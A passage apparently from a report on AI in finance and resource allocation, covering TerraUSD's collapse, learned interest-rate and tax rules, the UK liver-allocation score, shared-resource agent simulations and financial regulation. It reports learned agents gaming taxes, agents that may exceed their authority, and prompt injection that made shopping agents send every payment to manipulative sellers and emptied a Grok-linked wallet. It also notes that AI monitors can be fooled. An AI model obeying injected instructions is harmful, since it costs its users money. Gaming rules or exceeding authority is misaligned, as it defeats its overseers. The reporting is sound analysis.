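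The program followed its rule throughout. *Defending the Peg* (2026) attributes the collapse mainly to the lack of collateral and to panic selling, rather than to a coding error. The fee for redeeming TerraUSD for LUNA rose with volume, a feature the designers had added to stop traders from manipulating the LUNA price that the oracle reported. During the run, this fee discouraged redemptions, so most Anchor depositors sold their TerraUSD on exchanges instead. The fee slowed the creation of LUNA, but it also weakened the only mechanism for pushing TerraUSD's price back up.

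The new LUNA also put control of the blockchain at risk. Each coin carried one vote on how to run the blockchain, so anyone who bought enough of the nearly worthless coins could have taken control and changed its rules. Terraform exchanged a large amount of TerraUSD for LUNA to keep its own position, which added to the supply.

The exchange stopped on 13 May, when little value was left to protect. An earlier halt would have limited the damage to LUNA's holders, but announcing one could have started the run sooner. In the model in Uhlig (2022), *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash*, each holder redeems once the chance of a halt passes their own threshold. Uhlig fitted the model to the data and found that most holders redeemed only once a halt looked likely.

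Liu and colleagues put the value destroyed in TerraUSD's collapse at $50 billion, while US prosecutors put investors' losses at over $40 billion in *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* (2025). Small holders fared worst, with accounts holding less than 1,000 TerraUSD in Anchor losing 76% on average, compared with 26% for those holding more than 10 million. Both groups could see the same blockchain data, but the large holders left sooner, and some small holders bought more because the price looked low.

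### The secret rescue of 2021

TerraUSD had lost its peg before, in May 2021, when it fell below $0.92 and then recovered. Terraform's co-founder Do Kwon claimed the rule had restored the price by itself. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the rule had failed, and Kwon had arranged for a trading firm to buy millions of dollars of TerraUSD. He pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025 and received a 15-year sentence that December.

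People had brought about TerraUSD's earlier recovery by buying it, but investors took the recovery as evidence that the algorithm could withstand a crisis. By May 2022 the TerraUSD market was about nine times larger, and even much larger purchases failed to save it. An algorithm's record in a past crisis is therefore weak evidence of its reliability unless somebody has checked who else intervened.

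### Learning to set interest rates

People wrote TerraUSD's rule by hand. Reinforcement learning offers another way to find a rule, by letting a program try out policies in a simulated economy. Central banks generally raise interest rates when inflation is high or when output is above the level the economy can sustain. The percentage difference between actual and sustainable output is the output gap. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula that described US policy quite well:

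interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

With inflation at 4% and an output gap of 1%, the formula gives 7.5%.

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, looked for a better rule for setting interest rates. They used US data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and the output gap respond to interest rates and to their own past values. They made one estimate with linear equations and another with a neural network, which fitted the data 35% better. These estimates served as simulated economies for training a reinforcement learning program. Each quarter, the program received the current inflation and output gap, set an interest rate and earned a reward that shrank as either moved away from its target.

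The researchers then replayed the period using the learned rules to set interest rates. All of the rules did better than the Federal Reserve's actual interest rates and common Taylor-type rules. In the neural-network economy, the linear learned rules cut the central bank's loss, a penalty for missing its targets, by over 35%, and the nonlinear ones cut it by over 43%.

Those percentages overstate the program's performance, because the researchers tested it on the same estimated economy they had used to train it. Their data also stop just before the financial crisis of 2008. As a tougher test, they tried the linear rules in 11 other models of the economy, where these rules generally kept conditions more stable than the common ones did. They did not run this test on the nonlinear rules, which had produced the 43%.

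The technology in this study is now outdated, but other central banks are still pursuing the approach. Dundua and Gorgodze, in a working paper from the National Bank of Georgia, also find that the best learned rules are markedly nonlinear. Such a rule might respond twice as strongly to a rise in inflation from 6% to 7% as to a rise from 2% to 3%.

### Taxing simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Zheng and colleagues, applied reinforcement learning to taxes. In a small simulated world, workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and earn money by building houses. A planner program sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares out the revenue. Hinterlang and Tänzer describe its aim as a trade-off between equality and productivity. The workers are learning programs too, so they can adjust to each new tax schedule.

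Some of them learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 20 coins earned in a year and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 20 coins a year for two years pays 20 in tax, while one who earns 40 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 12.

With simulated workers, the planner improved the trade-off by 16% over a leading formula from tax theory. When human players replaced them, the learned taxes did only about as well as the formula on this measure, so the planner's advantage had depended partly on how the simulated workers behaved.

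### Managing a bank's cash

The most recent of these experiments used a language model. Banks make large payments to each other through systems that settle each payment individually and immediately, so the paying bank needs enough cash in its account to cover each one. Suppose a bank has $100 million, two routine payments of $40 million each waiting, and reason to expect an urgent payment of $90 million. Making the routine payments now would leave too little for the urgent one, but waiting would delay customers' payments needlessly if the urgent one never came.

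In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave a ChatGPT reasoning model written scenarios with sudden cash shortages and competing payments. Without special training, the model closely followed prudent practice. It recommended keeping a reserve while limiting delays. In the Bank of Canada's version of the paper, they conclude that general-purpose language models could automate routine cash management.

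Aldasoro and Desai are more cautious in the later journal version, where they ask whether such models can "assist" with these tasks and they call the scenarios stylised. This wording fits the evidence better because the model gave advice and moved no money.

When one bank holds money in reserve, another bank can miss a payment. If many banks used the same model and all delayed payments on its recommendation, payments could pile up even though each bank was being careful. Payment Expert (2026) reports that an International Monetary Fund paper warns of a similar risk with AI payment agents, whose use it describes as still experimental.

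An earlier study, which Hinterlang and Tänzer attribute to Castro and colleagues (2021), simulated two banks that used reinforcement learning to decide how much cash to set aside each morning. According to a summary by Finadium, a finance research firm, the banks found the cheapest policy in a simple setting and reduced their costs in more complex ones. But a national payment system has many more banks, and each one's best choice depends on what the others do.

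### People adapt to the rule

The main objection to learned policy rules dates from 1976, when the economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under the next.

Suppose that firms have expected 2% inflation for years, and that output follows this pattern:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

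A program rewarded mainly for high output would learn from past data that 4% inflation raises output by 1%, so it would keep interest rates low. Once firms notice, they expect 4% inflation and set prices and wages accordingly. The output gap returns to zero and only the higher inflation remains. If the program still relies on the same data, it may aim for even higher inflation.

Hinterlang and Tänzer accept that this could change their results, because their simulated economy responds in the same way whichever rule is in force.

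Anchor shows how quickly people can adapt when money is at stake. To attract borrowers, it paid them in its own token, which made borrowing cost less than deposits earned. Many users therefore borrowed TerraUSD and deposited it straight back. According to Liu and colleagues, such loans always made up at least 20% of the total and often as much as 60%, with higher shares when the practice was more profitable. A program that adjusted Anchor's terms according to demand for loans would have counted much of this borrowing as real demand.

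One reply to Lucas's objection is to keep retraining the program as behaviour changes. This could work for a blockchain lender, which can observe many decisions every day, but it is much harder for a central bank. The 20 years of data that Hinterlang and Tänzer used amount to only 80 quarters, and a year under a new policy adds four. People can also change their behaviour again in response to each retrained rule.

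Another reply is to build adaptation into the simulation, as *The AI Economist* did. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, proposes reinforcement learning as a way to model people who do not reason perfectly. Hinterlang and Tänzer describe an earlier version, in which households learned their best choices over time. Building in adaptation is a better answer than retraining, because it exposes a program to simulated reactions before the program affects anyone. But the simulated people have to learn as real people do. In the fund experiment in *Ex Machina*, two kinds of AI investor behaved very differently with the same payoffs, so the choice of simulated people could determine which policy looks best. The test with human players in the tax experiment is a useful check, although players in a short game have less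 time and reason to find loopholes than real taxpayers.

Hinterlang and Tänzer's comparison across 11 models is another partial answer, because models of that type usually let people's expectations respond to the policy. A rule that works in all 11 depends less on any one account of how people behave, but it can still fail if the models share a mistake.

A central bank can also benefit when firms adapt to its policy. If firms are confident that the bank will raise interest rates sharply when inflation picks up, they will expect less inflation and raise their prices less. For that, they need to be able to predict what the bank's rule will do. Firms can work out Taylor's formula on paper, but few could do the same with a neural network. The bank could publish the network, but traders could then search it for weaknesses. These seem good reasons to prefer a simple rule, even if a complex one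 scores somewhat better in a simulation.

### Does any central bank let AI decide?

No central bank appears to let AI make policy decisions today. Elvira Nabiullina, governor of the Bank of Russia, said in April 2026 that her bank uses AI mainly as an assistant for routine work and initial data analysis, and leaves the conclusions to specialists (www1.ru, *Nabiullina sets boundaries for AI*, 2026). Cecilia Skingsley, a senior official at the Bank for International Settlements, gave a reason for keeping people in charge: "We like to hold humans accountable" (quoted by The Mainstream, in remarks apparently from 2024).

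finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports that more than 60% of central bank respondents to a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, said AI did not yet support their core operations. The sample was small, since Reuters' *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI* describes a working group of only 10 central banks. A headline in Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a Bank for International Settlements survey found widespread adoption. Both findings can be true if central banks use AI mostly for supporting work.

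The European Central Bank uses AI for more than routine work. Since the end of 2022, a machine-learning model has helped its staff prepare monetary policy (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*). The model uses about 60 economic indicators to estimate a range in which inflation is likely to lie. If the bank's projection is near the bottom of that range or below it, inflation may turn out higher than the bank expects.

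In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model's range was mostly or entirely above the bank's projections for core inflation, which excludes energy and food. Core inflation was then 0.2 percentage points above those projections. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one year, and the bank's own staff chose the comparison.

The bank's Governing Council still sets interest rates, but the model can influence the members' views on inflation before they vote. Staff have used it to help produce the short-term forecast and to assess the risks around it. If the model misses a change in the economy, the forecast and the risk assessment may therefore be wrong in the same direction. Arce and colleagues add that such models may reduce the need for expert judgement, which is one of the few ways to catch this kind of error.

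## AI systems that allocate scarce and shared resources

The European Central Bank's model informs people who then vote on interest rates. The model that ranks UK patients for donor livers has a more direct effect, because the patient it ranks first gets the next offer. It is a statistical model fitted to past patients' records and doesn't use a language model or reinforcement learning. But its designers had to express in numbers what a transplant should achieve, and any AI system that allocates a scarce resource depends on a similar decision.

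### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver at any time, according to agediscrimination.info. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, replaced regional lists with a national one for many of the available livers. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

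For each liver, a computer calculates a score for every patient on the list:

transplant benefit score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years. If a patient's predicted survival in that period is 4.4 years with the liver and 2 years without it, her score is 2.4 years. The predictions use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if her doctors decline it, the offer goes to the patient with the next highest score.

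In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the algorithm AI because its formula is derived from data and is too complex for a doctor or patient to work through mentally. A reader objected in the comments that the method is Cox regression, a long-established way to estimate how factors such as age affect the risk of death. The reader is right about the method, but a patient who cannot work out her own score has the same difficulty whether or not the method is called AI.

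The score does not decide every transplant. Emergency patients come first, and a random draw reserves 10% of the livers that reach the ordinary list for patients with less typical problems, such as unbearable itching. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped still go to hospitals, which choose the patient.

### What the five-year limit does

Suppose a liver transplant would give a 30-year-old woman 1.6 more years of life within the next five years and 20 more over her lifetime. It would give a 65-year-old man 2.2 more years within five years and 7 over his lifetime. Because the score counts only the first five years, it ranks the man first, even though the woman would gain more years over her lifetime.

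The designers chose five years because they didn't have enough data for a longer period. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would understate what younger people gain.

In 2024, researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit. Older and younger patients were about equally ill by the usual blood-test measures, but their median scores differed sharply.

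| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

Five years is 1,826 days, and most patients of any age live nearly that long after a transplant. The second row is almost the same for both groups, so the first row determines the ranking. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the score mostly measures how soon someone will die without a liver, although its designers introduced it to account for survival after a transplant as well.

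There is a reasonable case for putting the most urgent patient first. If another liver will arrive in a year, the man in the example may be dead by then, while the woman will probably still be alive, so giving him the first liver and her the second could save both. But if more urgent patients keep joining the list, she can stay near the bottom until she is too ill for surgery. The case also depends on the 263-day prediction being right, and the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might have distorted such predictions.

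The score also ignores quality of life during the wait, counting each day the same whether a patient is well enough to work or can only rest. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a 39-year-old who waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

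### The health service's reply

In November 2023, the Financial Times reported on the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found out by accident that the score existed. Her doctors could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. A liver specialist told the paper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that the specialist's claim was wrong. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 by other routes. These figures disprove the literal claim, but judging whether the score is fair to younger patients would require knowing how many people of each age were waiting and how ill they were. agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

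The health service also says that the scheme saves lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. They are statisticians and doctors who help run the scheme, but they based the finding on national records.

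Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) groups adults by the year they joined the non-emergency list. Before the scheme, 10–11% had died or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted part of this period. The score and the national list also started on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate.

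### The error about cancer

The first version of the model used in the UK's liver allocation scheme predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) used the case to argue for more transparency. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the model's score.

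The designers had fitted separate equations for patients with and without cancer, using different records. The patients in the cancer records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each equation could look sensible by itself, so the error showed up only when someone ran the same hypothetical patient through both.

Defenders of the score pointed out that some young people with cancer have fairly stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify giving some of them lower priority, but not using a formula that predicts a longer life for the same person if they get cancer.

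NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the formula in October 2022, four and a half years after launch. In May 2023 it corrected the formula again, so that being in hospital no longer affected the result for patients without cancer, but it kept the five-year limit. The Ninety Month Review also records that in September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, that change altered how many patients appeared on the lists for named offers. Knight Capital's losses also began with a change that nobody had checked properly, but Knight could count them within the hour.

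### The redesign

A committee of NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from that September, supports several of the committee's recommendations, including a simpler score based on need, with allowance for quality of life, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would also get a calculator for their own scores and a way to appeal. PSC Support says earlier changes were still not in place more than five years after the health service agreed to them, and implies that this was partly because the computer systems were not fit for purpose.

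Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter about the cancer error, so at least one critic of the old score will help design the new one.

Every replacement for the five-year limit has a drawback. The health service now has longer records, so it could count ten or twenty years, but counting a whole lifetime would put most older patients at the back of the queue. Narayanan and colleagues suggest better data, or a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients close to what society considers fair. They prefer both to removing age from the formula, though they concede that removing it is easier to defend to the public. Data cannot settle how many years for a 65-year-old are worth 20 years for a 30-year-old, yet a formula that maximises a total has an answer built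 in, so Narayanan and colleagues want the public to debate such questions.

Simple priority rules can have the same problem. In the UK, children used to rank behind adults for hearts from adult donors. Doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times as long, and on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority for these hearts, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports.

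### AI agents fishing from one lake

In the liver scheme, a central authority decides who gets what. AI agents working for different owners may instead share a resource, such as water or computing time, with nobody in charge. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested how language models handle this in a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing task, five copies of one model share a lake. Each month they privately choose how many tons to catch, and they can talk to each other between catches. The other two tasks involve sheep on a shared pasture and factories that pollute.

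Suppose the lake can hold 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. The five agents can take 10 tons each every month forever, since the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 12, only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. After another month of the same catches, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake.

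Most of the models tested in 2024 destroyed the shared stock, and the best preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other helped, as did a line in the prompt telling them what would happen if everyone took more than a stated amount. This kind of prompt is called universalization, after the moral question "what if everybody did that?" *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could preserve the stock with or without the extra line, while smaller ones needed it.

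The line encouraged good behaviour, but it also included the sustainable catch, which nobody knows exactly in a real fishery. The herding experiment had a similar weakness, since its prompt specified when copying others would benefit the agents. The models are also old now, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

A more lasting problem is that these agents all ran on the same model with similar instructions. If one owner tells an agent to catch as much as it can, good judgement by the other four may not be enough to protect the fish. Suppose four agents take their sustainable 10 tons each and the fifth takes 30. The lake falls to 30 tons and recovers to 60. The four cut their catch to 6 tons each, but the fifth takes 30 again, which leaves 6 tons. To prevent this, someone must be able to limit the fifth agent's catch.

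### A planner that gives less to people who keep everything

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) put an AI planner in charge of a shared pool of resources. Each round, the planner divided them among several players, who then chose how much to keep and how much to return. If they returned too little, there was less to share later.

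The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then used reinforcement learning to train the planner in games with these imitations, rewarding it for the players' total return. Finally, they had the planner allocate resources to real people. It produced more for them than two simpler approaches, one that gave freely to everyone and one that rewarded players according to what they contributed.

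The planner gave players more when the pool was full, and temporarily gave less to those who did not contribute. For example, a player who usually got 10 units and kept all of them might get 4 in the next round, then return to 10 after contributing again. A permanent cut would have left her with little to contribute and no reason to cooperate.

This planner kept its advantage with real people, unlike the one that set taxes in *The AI Economist*. Training it against imitations of human players probably helped, because this exposed it to similar mistakes and grudges. Koster and colleagues also studied what the planner had learned and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The rule performed about as well as the planner, and players preferred it.

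The game does not distinguish between people who won't contribute and people who can't, which matters in real shortages. A farmer who returns nothing to a shared fund may be selfish or may have lost her harvest. A planner that responds only to the missing contribution cuts her share either way, even if she needs more because her harvest failed. She would need a way to explain, which the players did not have. The planner's reward also depended on total return, so it could score well while one player did badly throughout.

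It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond a small group with one pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies networks in which each participant has a small pool of its own and exchanges resources only with neighbours. In such a network, a planner that punishes one participant can also harm several others who depend on that participant.

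### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Markets also allocate customers among sellers, and language models may soon do much of the choosing. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. Some agents act for businesses, and others act for customers who want things like a Mexican meal or a building contractor. The customers' agents search for suitable businesses, exchange messages with them, compare proposals and pay.

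The customers' agents favoured the first proposal to arrive so strongly that speed gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. Suppose one restaurant offers the right meal for $30 and another offers it for $24 two seconds later. If an agent accepts the first offer, its owner pays $6 more than necessary and the cheaper restaurant loses a customer. If every agent does this, restaurants will spend on faster software, and the fastest will have little reason to lower its price.

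The researchers also had some businesses use manipulative messages, including invented awards, false claims of popularity and prompt injection, the method that had also emptied the wallet linked to Grok. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Whether honest sellers got any business therefore depended on the customer's model, which the sellers could not choose.

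Some remedies do not require a better model. A marketplace could hold back all proposals for ten seconds and release them together in random order. This would remove the reward for speed, but an agent that always picked the top of the list would then choose at random. Sorting by total price would serve customers better when the meals are the same, but it would be worse for building work, where the cheapest contractor may do a poor job. *Magentic Marketplace* concludes that search order becomes critical when agents favour first proposals, and that markets open to manipulation need ways to establish trust.

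These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. But the tests of agents that handle money showed that a newer model is not always harder to trick, so a marketplace should repeat the tests with each new model.

### Why these errors stay hidden

When Aave's agent undervalued staked ether in March, traders found the error within minutes because they could compare the agent's price with the market price and profit from the difference. The liver allocation system ranked patients with cancer too low for years. Its scores can't be checked against a market price, and nobody earns money by finding such an error.

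It is also harder to identify who lost. Aave's borrowers could look up how much collateral liquidators had taken, and the treasury could refund them. A patient who dies on the waiting list might have died under any ranking, so her family does not know whether a better formula would have got her a liver. The restaurant with the $24 meal may not know there was a customer.

Past allocations can also mislead the people who check the system. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of pneumonia complications for patients with asthma. These patients had fewer complications in the records, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them safe. An allocation system that learns from its own results can make the same mistake, judging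 that people need less help when they did well because of the help it gave them.

### What an outcome audit would check

Auditors have to track the people who did not get the resource as well as those who did, because survival after transplants can stay high while people die on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant counts deaths and removals from the list. Many allocation systems could not do the same, because a lender or a marketplace usually doesn't know what happens to the people it turns away.

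Overall figures can also hide harm to a small group. In a made-up list of 1,000 patients, 150 have cancer. Under a new score, deaths fall from 90 to 65 among patients without cancer and rise from 10 to 20 among those with it. Total deaths fall from 100 to 85, so the scheme has met its target, but patients with cancer now die twice as often. The auditors should therefore report results separately by age, disease and region, and choose the groups before they see the figures.

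Testers can find some errors without waiting for data on deaths. They can take an imaginary patient, change a single fact and recalculate the score. Adding cancer should not lengthen predicted survival without a transplant. Making a patient ten years younger should not move her from the top of the list to the bottom unless the designers are prepared to defend that in public. Thousands of such tests cost almost nothing, and they would have exposed the cancer error before 2018. Testers can check a shopping agent the same way, by giving it the same offers in a different order and seeing whether its choice changes.

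The auditors also need the power to get a fault fixed. The liver scheme had a monitoring committee, yet some agreed changes took more than five years. A deadline for each correction, with a public explanation if the health service misses it, would make such delays harder to ignore.

### What an appeal would need

Patients cannot challenge a score they don't know about. Meredith learned how the formula scored her only after she found a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team. A calculator lets a patient enter her own details, change her age or a blood result, and see the effect without having to understand Cox regression.

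Surgeons have to use a donor liver within hours, which leaves no time for an appeal, so patients need to challenge their priority in advance. If a clerk has entered an old blood result that makes a patient look healthier than she is, a doctor could check and correct it the same day. If she complains that the score ignores constant itching, a panel could give her extra points under published criteria. The 2025 review recommended standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

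Every successful appeal moves another patient down the list. The panel therefore has to apply the same criteria to patients who did not appeal, or appeals will favour those with the most time, education and persistent relatives. The panel should count complaints about the five-year limit itself and pass them to the body that can change the formula, because an exception for one 30-year-old would not help other young patients. Twenty similar appeals from people under 40 would give an early warning, which prices could not, that the limit may need review.

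The deadline for deciding an appeal should depend on how quickly delay does harm. In the Edinburgh modelling, the median older patient had 263 days to live without a transplant, so a six-month appeal would use up most of that time. A restaurant that loses customers to faster rivals can wait longer, but its owner needs a record of which offers the customer's agent received, and in what order, to tell whether the agent was biased or the menu was bad.

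## The rules that apply to AI in finance

Financial rules usually place duties on a firm, so they depend on there being one that a supervisor can inspect, fine or close. Few binding financial rules mention AI. A trading firm has the same duties whether its orders come from a hand-written formula or a language model.

### Trading algorithms in the EU

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. A detailed regulation under that law sets out how investment firms must control their algorithmic trading programs.

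Before a firm uses a new or substantially changed algorithm, it must test it away from the live market and get approval from someone chosen by senior management. It must then start running the algorithm with preset limits on orders and positions. Every year, the firm's risk staff must assess its algorithms and controls and write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also stress-test its systems at twice the highest message traffic of the past six months.

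During trading, the trader in charge and independent risk staff must both watch the algorithm in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange, and a control that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

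These rules would have addressed much of what went wrong at Knight Capital. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an alert after five seconds would have reached staff when the positions totalled roughly $12.5 million. The limit on repeated executions would have been more useful, because it takes effect without staff having to work out what is wrong.

The rules fit learning programs less well. A Q-learning program changes its scores after every trade. No single change is substantial, but after 100,000 trades the program may follow a different strategy from the one the firm tested. The firm can solve this by freezing the scores and testing each new version before it trades. This is harder with a language model from an outside supplier, because the supplier may change the model without adequate notice, as the Financial Stability Board warns.

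### Brokers and banks in the United States

The US market access rule makes the broker responsible for every order that reaches an exchange through its connection. If a hedge fund's AI agent sends a mistaken order, the broker's controls have to block it, and the broker generally can't leave those controls to the fund. The rule doesn't require the broker to test the agent or examine how it reached its decision, so a harmful strategy made up of ordinary-looking orders can pass the controls.

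FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, requires employees to pass an exam and register as traders if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm. If a language model writes most of the code, a firm still has to decide which employee is responsible for the design.

FINRA said in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its December 2025 annual oversight report added a discussion of AI agents, warning that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. The report suggests that firms restrict what agents can access, record their actions and decide where a person must step in. Firms do not have to follow these suggestions, but a broker that ignores them may break FINRA's binding rules on supervision.

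US banks have long had guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a wrong or misused model. The best-known version, from 2011, calls for models to be checked by people who did not build them and who have enough authority to challenge them. The Financial Stability Board now cites a 2026 text from the Federal Reserve and other agencies. Such guidance describes good practice but does not have the force of a regulation.

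### What the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are judging individuals' creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list does not include trading, so a model that trades billions of euros of shares is not high-risk, even though one that decides whether someone gets a €500 credit card is.

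This is because the Act mainly protects individuals. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) call this focus understandable but warn that current rules may not do enough to address risks to the whole financial system.

The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, keep records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them, but it has postponed these duties to December 2027. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions in lending, the applicant can generally ask for a human to review the outcome. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

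The high-risk list also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, and systems for triaging emergency patients. An EU counterpart of the UK's liver score could fall into one of these categories, but only if it counted as AI. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, which excludes rules written entirely by people. Much of what Chaos Labs published about its risk agents describes formulas written by people, so the agents might not have counted as AI under the Act.

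### The Financial Stability Board's menu

The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices cover more kinds of AI use than the AI Act's high-risk list, but they are not binding. The June draft calls them a "menu" and says they are not an international standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the board did not design them for the risks of the most advanced AI models, although some would help with those too. Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), still expects them to influence supervisors, who could ask a bank why it has not followed one of them.

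Four practices apply to the whole organisation. Directors decide how much AI risk to accept and may ban some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas. The firm keeps an inventory of its AI systems and names who is responsible for each one. Some banks that run agents also record which tools each agent can use, and "certify" an agent only for certain tasks.

The other eight practices cover a system from the first proposal to its retirement. A system can be dangerous without being important. An agent that sorts documents may be unimportant to the bank, but it could do great harm if it can also open customer accounts. A firm that reserved its strictest controls for important systems would not apply them to this agent.

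The Financial Stability Board suggests that agents handling money should need two approvals for payments above a set value, have no direct access to payment systems, and have every transaction recorded. It wants firms to give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and to test how it behaves with other agents. This kind of test could have exposed how Grok's reply led to Bankrbot's payment.

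People cannot watch every decision once a firm has many agents, so the draft also allows other AI systems to do some of the monitoring, while the firm and its staff remain accountable. This is realistic, but the language-model judges that approved a fake bridge show that an AI monitor can be deceived by the same trick as the agent it monitors.

In one case study, the practices worked as intended. A large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing non-AI model. In tests it did not consistently outperform the old model, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The report gives no comparable account of a bank that skipped the tests, though.

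### The replies and the final report

The board's page of responses to the draft includes comments from banking associations in the United States, Germany and Spain (FSB, 2026). GFMA (2026), which speaks for large banks and other capital-markets firms, broadly agreed with the draft's account of the benefits and risks and welcomed its statement that not adopting AI can be a risk in itself.

Better Markets' *Response to Consultation* also praised that balance, even though the group campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The response called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", but herding and runs happen between institutions. Although the draft warns that shared models could make firms act alike, a bank that follows all 12 practices still can't see what its competitors' agents are about to do.

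The final report appeared on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the board strengthened its recommendations on agents in response to the feedback and to growing interest from firms. It now says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, and firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

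A good trigger for requiring approval would depend on how an action affects other people. If a risk agent had to get approval for any change that would expose more than $1 million of loans to liquidation, the price-cap update on Aave in March would have needed it, even though the update stayed within the 3% limit. Liquidators repaid about $26.6 million of debt after that update. The agent or a separate program would have to calculate the effect first, and borrowers would be worse off if a necessary change waited overnight for approval.

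The board also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now says that they "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a bank can usually assume that an employee who has done a job well for a year will do it the same way tomorrow. An agent may not, because its capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the report as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). For example, Grok's wallet reportedly gained new transfer functions from a stranger's gift.

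The practices remain voluntary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final version as a toolkit that firms can adapt to their own risks, and reports that the board will update it as needed.

### Proposals for the system as a whole

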